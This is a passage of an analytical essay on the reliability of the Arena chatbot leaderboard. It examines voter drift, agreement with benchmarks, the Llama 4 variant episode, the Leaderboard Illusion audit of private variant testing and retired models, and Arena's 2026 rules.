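Chiang and colleagues describe the method as effective and report a true positive rate of 90%. That term normally means the share of abnormal users that a test detects, which was 52% at the stricter setting. The paper's figure is the share of flagged users who were abnormal, 13 of 14. The looser setting detects most of the abnormal users but also flags about a third of the ordinary ones.

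Even the result of 13 correct flags out of 14 depends on half of the test group being abnormal. If only 2% of a site's voters were abnormal and the test performed equally well, about four in five of the users it flagged would be ordinary people. The test also needs a reasonably long voting record, but Arena's average user had cast fewer than three votes.

According to Jung and colleagues, later research has found that people can deliberately manipulate voting leaderboards like Arena. When two models have almost the same score, very few votes can be enough to change their order.

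### Voters are getting harder to please

Arena pools votes from different months, which could be a problem if voters' standards change. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, tested for this with 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024. They used only models that stayed the same throughout, either dated versions that companies promise not to alter or open-weight models with fixed parameters.

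For the same pair of unchanged models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month and averaged 17.1% over the whole period. The share rose in all fourteen pairs that had plenty of votes in both 2023 and 2024, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. Across the whole site it barely changed (19.4% in the first month and 20.6% in the last), because better models were added as fast as voters became stricter.

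Chen and colleagues tested whether harder prompts explained the rise by adjusting for language, length and seven measures of difficulty, and the rise hardly changed. It also appeared when they followed the same voters over time, at 1.90 points a month, and voters who joined later were harsher from their first vote. However, the data contained no prompt text, so the prompts may have become harder in ways that the measures missed. The researchers identified voters by network address, which several people can share.

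The ranking held up well. In 2024 voters rejected both answers more often, but the stronger model's share of decisive votes (those for one answer or the other) showed no trend, with a margin of error of about 1.9 points either way over the seven months.

The gaps between scores are less reliable than the order of the models. In their own ratings, Chen and colleagues count a "both are bad" vote as half a win for each model, just like a tie. Suppose a model wins two-thirds of decisive votes against another, and the share of votes that are decisive drops from 70% to 56%, about the fall they measured in 2024. Its lead would shrink from about 83 points to 66, even if neither model changed. Part of any narrowing at the top of such a leaderboard could therefore come from voters becoming harder to please.

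### Agreement with tests that have right answers

If Arena measures ability as well as taste, its ranking should resemble the rankings from tests with right answers. Liu and colleagues compared the ranking of 23 models on Arena's style-controlled leaderboard of April 2025 with their rankings on several such tests. The rank correlation was 0.92 with IFEval, in which a program checks whether answers follow precise instructions, and 0.82 with MixEval, a set of questions with known answers that resemble real users' requests.

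Those correlations are high, but the 23 models ranged from 10th to 119th place on Arena, and almost any sensible test would score GPT-4o above a model with two billion parameters. Among the ten highest-placed models, the correlation with Arena, calculated from the published scores, is only about 0.41 for IFEval and 0.49 for MixEval. With so few models, chance alone could produce figures of that size. The tests separate good models from poor ones much as Arena does, but the order of the good models, which headlines focus on, matches Arena's much less closely.

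LLM judges don't reliably reproduce Arena's order either. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) ranked models by having a judge compare each one with a single reference model. Over a range of reference models, these rankings had an average correlation with Arena's of 0.48 (Kendall's tau), meaning they ordered about 74% of pairs the same way. Their correlation with the ranking the judge produced by comparing every pair of models was 0.90, so using a single reference model explains little of the disagreement with Arena. Most of it probably comes from differences between the judge's preferences and those of Arena's voters.

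*RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) compared votes with a wider set of tests in a small experiment. Ten AI agents each trained the same base model into an assistant, and a separate site modelled on Arena then collected votes on the results. The ratings correlated at 0.77 with GPQA, which consists of graduate-level science questions, and at 0.82 with SciCode, which tests scientific programming. The correlations with two mathematics competitions were 0.10 and −0.30, too weak to distinguish from chance with ten models.

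The model with the best score on one of those competitions, AIME, ranked eighth of ten in the votes. Its long reasoning before answering helped it on AIME but hurt it on the voting site, where the reasoning used up the whole length limit in 8.6% of its answers. Tests with right answers can distort results too. One model scored 2.3% on GPQA largely because it left out the required final line in 1,504 of 1,584 answers, a fault that a human reader would probably forgive.

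The agents then received the votes on their own models and had three more days of training. In a second round of voting, eight of the ten models rose relative to a reference model in the style-controlled ratings, but their test scores hardly changed. The models that gained most with voters were not the ones that improved most on the tests (the correlation between the changes in rating and in test results was −0.19).

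## Audits of how the leaderboard was run

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4, a family of open-weight models, and its Arena entry debuted in second place. The entry, listed as Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, was a version Meta had tuned to appeal to human voters, not the Maverick model that people could download. Arena's operators soon published more than 2,000 of its battles, along with a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced on 8 April. They wrote that Meta should have made the customisation clearer and that Meta's reading of their policy "did not match what we expect from model providers". TechCrunch reported that when they added the downloadable Maverick, it placed 32nd, behind several models that were months old.

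The votes for the experimental version were genuine, but readers took them as a verdict on a different model.

### Counting the hidden models

Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) made a much broader criticism, based on 2 million battles, 243 models and 42 providers from January 2024 to April 2025. The lead authors work at Cohere, which has its own models on Arena, and their co-authors include researchers at Princeton, Stanford and MIT. Cohere's staff had noticed that one of their models rarely appeared in battles. When they asked why in November 2024, they learned that some companies were testing several unreleased models at once.

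Arena removes tests of unreleased models from the data it publishes, so the researchers collected their own data. Between January and March 2025, their program ran 5,864 battles, asking the models "Who are you?" and voting only for ties. In the month before Llama 4 came out, 27 unreleased models identified themselves as Meta's. Google had 10 and Amazon had 7. A smaller sample from Arena's leaderboard for image tasks included 16 more from Meta.

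Some of these identifications are based on a single answer, and models can misidentify their maker. Arena's experimental systems, which pass prompts to other companies' models, gave their name as ChatGPT. But LMArena didn't dispute the count, and the conference abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion* still gives the figure of 27, though it no longer names Meta.

Singh and colleagues call this testing an undisclosed privilege of a few large companies. In LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, the company replied that it had published its rules in March 2024 and that any provider could test as many variants as the site had room for. Cohere itself had tested nine since January, two to three times as many as xAI or OpenAI. (Singh and colleagues counted six, at least four of which Cohere had submitted for the audit's own experiments.)

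Both accounts could be true. Permission to test many variants is of little use to a provider that doesn't know about it. LMArena promised to state explicitly in a future policy that everyone could test many variants, which suggests the existing text wasn't clear.

### The best of many variants

A model's measured Arena score is its true score plus random error from which votes came in. If a provider tests many variants and publishes only the highest score, that score will be too high on average, even if the variants are identical.

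The number of votes determines how large the luck is. Against evenly matched opponents, the standard error of a score is about

347 / √(number of votes)

or 6.3 points after 3,000 votes. The highest of 50 random draws from a bell curve lies about 2.25 standard errors above the average, so the best of 50 identical entries should score about 14 points too high. LMArena simulated this and found a gain of about 11 points. Ties could explain the difference, because half a win adds less noise than a full win or loss. If 30% of the votes were ties, the expected gain would be about 12 points. Singh and colleagues get 17.7 in their appendix, using an approximation that is too high for 50 draws.

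An 11-point gain is a small difference in quality, but it can move a model many places up the leaderboard. In late November 2026, only eight points separated the 17th model from the 30th.

Cohere tried the experiment on the real site with two identical copies of its Aya-Vision-8B model. They scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. LMArena, which gives the lower score as 1054, objected that the paper reporting the test had left out the confidence intervals. These overlapped widely, at 27 points either way for the higher score and about 20 for the lower. With errors that large, two identical entries would land about 14 points apart on average, so chance alone would produce a gap like this one. This supports LMArena's reading of the scores and also the paper's point that a second entry can gain a few places.

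Most of the dispute was about variants that differ from one another. LMArena objected to a simulated gain of 100 points or more in the paper's first version, from April 2025. In its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, LMArena pointed out that the researchers had chosen the width of the bell curve from which they drew the variants' scores, and that this width determines the result.

That objection is correct. For the best of ten variants to average 100 points above the mean, the variants' scores need a standard deviation of about 65 points. The revised version of May 2025 gives a gain of 50 points from 20 variants, which requires a standard deviation of about 27, though its main text still includes the claim of 100 points from ten. The real spread is unknown outside the companies, but Cohere's results provide one hint. Two versions of Aya-Vision-32B, both of which Cohere considered good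 enough to release, scored 1059 and 1097. Some of that 38-point gap is probably luck.

LMArena regards gains from real differences between variants as legitimate, because a benchmark should help providers find their best model. This defence is reasonable if people can use the winning variant, which they couldn't with Llama 4. But "best" here means most popular with Arena's voters, and a company that tests 27 variants is much more likely to find one that suits their tastes than a company that tests only one. In another simulation by Singh and colleagues, a weaker family of models overtook a stronger one in this way.

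More votes don't remove that advantage, but they do reduce the effect of luck. If a model collects as many new votes after its release as it did in testing, and Arena pools the two sets, the part of its score due to luck halves on average.

Providers can also benefit from luck without any private testing. In *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a leaderboard where every entry is public and votes follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly. They proved that submitting copies of a model still raises its provider's chance of coming first, as long as the model has a reasonable but uncertain chance of winning. Each copy gives the provider another chance at a lucky score. Adding a copy also changes the other models' scores, but with enough votes that effect is too small to cancel the benefit.

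Hays and colleagues propose asking each provider to rank its own models. If the votes contradict that ranking, all the models involved receive the lowest of their scores, so a copy can't outscore an identical model by luck. The method makes submitting copies nearly useless, and in their simulations it also improved the leaderboard's accuracy, even when providers sometimes ranked their own models wrongly.

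### Which models voters see

Singh and colleagues also found that Arena showed some models far more often than others. For each provider, they took the highest share of a day's battles that any one of its models appeared in. These shares ranged from 3.3% for Reka, a small company, to 34% for Google and OpenAI.

The daily samples were small: OpenAI's figure comes from 34 of 100 battles, and Reka's from 5 of 151. That gap is too large to be chance, but the choice of measure exaggerates it. Google had 25 models in the sample and Reka had one, so Google had many more chances of an unusually high day. The researchers criticise the scores for the same effect, in which picking the best of many results inflates the figure.

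A model's age also affected how often it appeared. OpenAI's 34% was for GPT-4.5 on the day after the date in its version name, while Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, about a year old, appeared in 1.7% of a day's battles. LMArena replied that it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to improve the experience for users. This differs from the active sampling rule in the Chatbot Arena paper, and Singh and colleagues saw no evidence that the rule was in use.

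Frequent appearances make a model's score more precise, though they don't raise it in themselves, because the regression corrects for them. They also give the provider more data. A company that runs its model on its own servers sees every prompt that Arena sends to it, while providers whose models run elsewhere could request only 20% of the data on their models. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, compared with 29.7% for 83 open-weight models combined.

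LMArena objected that "The Leaderboard Illusion" put open models' share at 8.8% when the official figure was 40.9%. The lower figure covers only fully open-source models, while LMArena's also includes open-weight models. The revised paper puts the fully open-source share at 8.9%, and adding open-weight models brings it to 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure.

### Retired models

According to the audit by Singh and colleagues, 205 of the 243 public models averaged ten or fewer battles between 3 March and 23 April 2025, although Arena's code listed only 47 as retired. The audit's percentages imply that about 38 of the 205 were on that official list, so about 167 had almost stopped appearing in battles without notice, although Singh and colleagues describe all 205 as silently retired.

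80% of proprietary models were retired or inactive, compared with nearly 90% of open ones. Arena had officially retired 30% of the proprietary models but only 2.4% of the open-weight ones, so nearly all the retired or inactive open-weight models had been dropped without an announcement.

Retiring a model can bias the scores of the remaining models. The Bradley–Terry method assumes that each model has a single strength that explains all its votes, old and new. If users' prompts change after a model is retired, its votes come only from the old prompts, while the remaining models also receive votes on the new ones.

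Singh and colleagues demonstrated this with four simulated models and two kinds of task. The first task dominated the first 1,000 battles and the second became more common in the next 1,000. These were the other models' win rates against model D:

| Model | First task | Second task |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 80% |
| B | 90% | 20% |
| C | 70% | 10% |

If D stays, B and C often lose to it in the second half, and their scores fall. If D leaves halfway, B and C still benefit from their early wins but avoid those losses. In that case, B and C finished too high in the ranking, and A and D finished too low.

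Singh and colleagues found that the share of Arena prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. The simulated reversals are extreme, though, and with only four models, losing one matters far more than it would among hundreds. The simulation shows how the bias arises, but not how large it is on the real leaderboard. In its reply, LMArena didn't contest the argument and promised to mark retired models clearly.

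The researchers also warn that retiring models could split the models into groups with no battles between them, making scores impossible to compare across groups. This is less of a concern as long as old battles stay in the record and new models are compared with models already on the leaderboard.

### Training on Arena data

Singh and colleagues tested whether Arena data helps a provider climb the leaderboard by training three versions of a Cohere model with seven billion parameters. The versions differed only in the share of training examples that came from Arena. The researchers then used GPT-4o to judge each version's answers against those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users.

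| Share of Arena data | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, which is the "112%" gain in the paper's abstract. Most of the improvement came from the first 30%. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, hardly changed, and the researchers conclude that the gains were specific to Arena.

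LMArena objected that no human had voted on any of these answers, so the experiment couldn't support a claim about Arena scores. Singh and colleagues cite a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard and Arena's rankings, but a test can rank existing models well and still give wrong estimates of the effect of a change in training. The *RSI Arena* experiment described earlier is better evidence here because people voted in it. Most models in that experiment rose in the ratings but not in their test scores.

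The audit's experiment also didn't compare Arena data with ordinary chat data from another source. The Arena examples replaced a mixture of mathematics, code, multilingual tasks and instructions, so they might have made the model better at conversation in general, which MMLU couldn't detect. The results show that Arena data helps a model answer Arena-like prompts, but not that it makes the model worse, or no better, elsewhere. Even so, access to the data is an advantage on a site where many prompts recur, and Arena now sells samples of its feedback.

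### The rules in 2026

Arena's current policy has two versions with nearly the same rules: *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated on 30 April 2026, and *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, which is undated. The rules address what happened with Llama 4. A provider that wants a public score before general release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release, and must release it within two weeks. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the released version.

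Providers can still test multiple unreleased variants under code names if the site has capacity. Each variant stays on the site until it has at least 1,000 votes or the provider withdraws it, and Arena gives the results only to the provider. If a variant later becomes public, Arena marks its score as preliminary until it has "enough" fresh votes.

In 2025 LMArena promised to require 2,000 fresh votes when a provider tested more than ten variants in parallel. The newer rule covers every model tested this way but doesn't specify how many fresh votes are needed. The number matters because after 1,000 votes, the best of 50 identical variants would score about 25 points too high.

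At least one model in every battle must be public, and at least 20% of battles must be between two public models. Unreleased models can therefore appear in up to 80% of battles. Public models usually have equal chances of selection, but Arena can adjust those chances to benefit the leaderboard or its users. The April version lists extra battles for new and leading models as an example of such an adjustment.

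Arena states that reweighting votes keeps its scores unbiased however it sets each pair of models' chance of appearing. This works for pairs that appear rarely, but not for pairs that have stopped appearing, because a retired model has no votes on today's prompts to reweight.

Singh and colleagues had made five recommendations, and Arena's current rules fully meet one of them.

| Recommendation | Arena's rules in 2026 | Met? |
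|---|---|---|
| Publish all scores, including those from private tests | Only the provider receives private scores | No |
| Set a public limit on private variants, such as three at once | No fixed limit | No |
| Retire equal shares of proprietary, open-weight and open-source models | No such requirement | No |
| Choose pairs by active sampling | Usually equal chances, with exceptions | Partly |
| List every retired model | A public list of models retired from battles | Yes |

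Singh and colleagues also asked providers to disclose how many variants they had tested before a launch. Arena could publish that number without revealing private scores, and readers could then estimate how much of a new model's lead might be due to luck.
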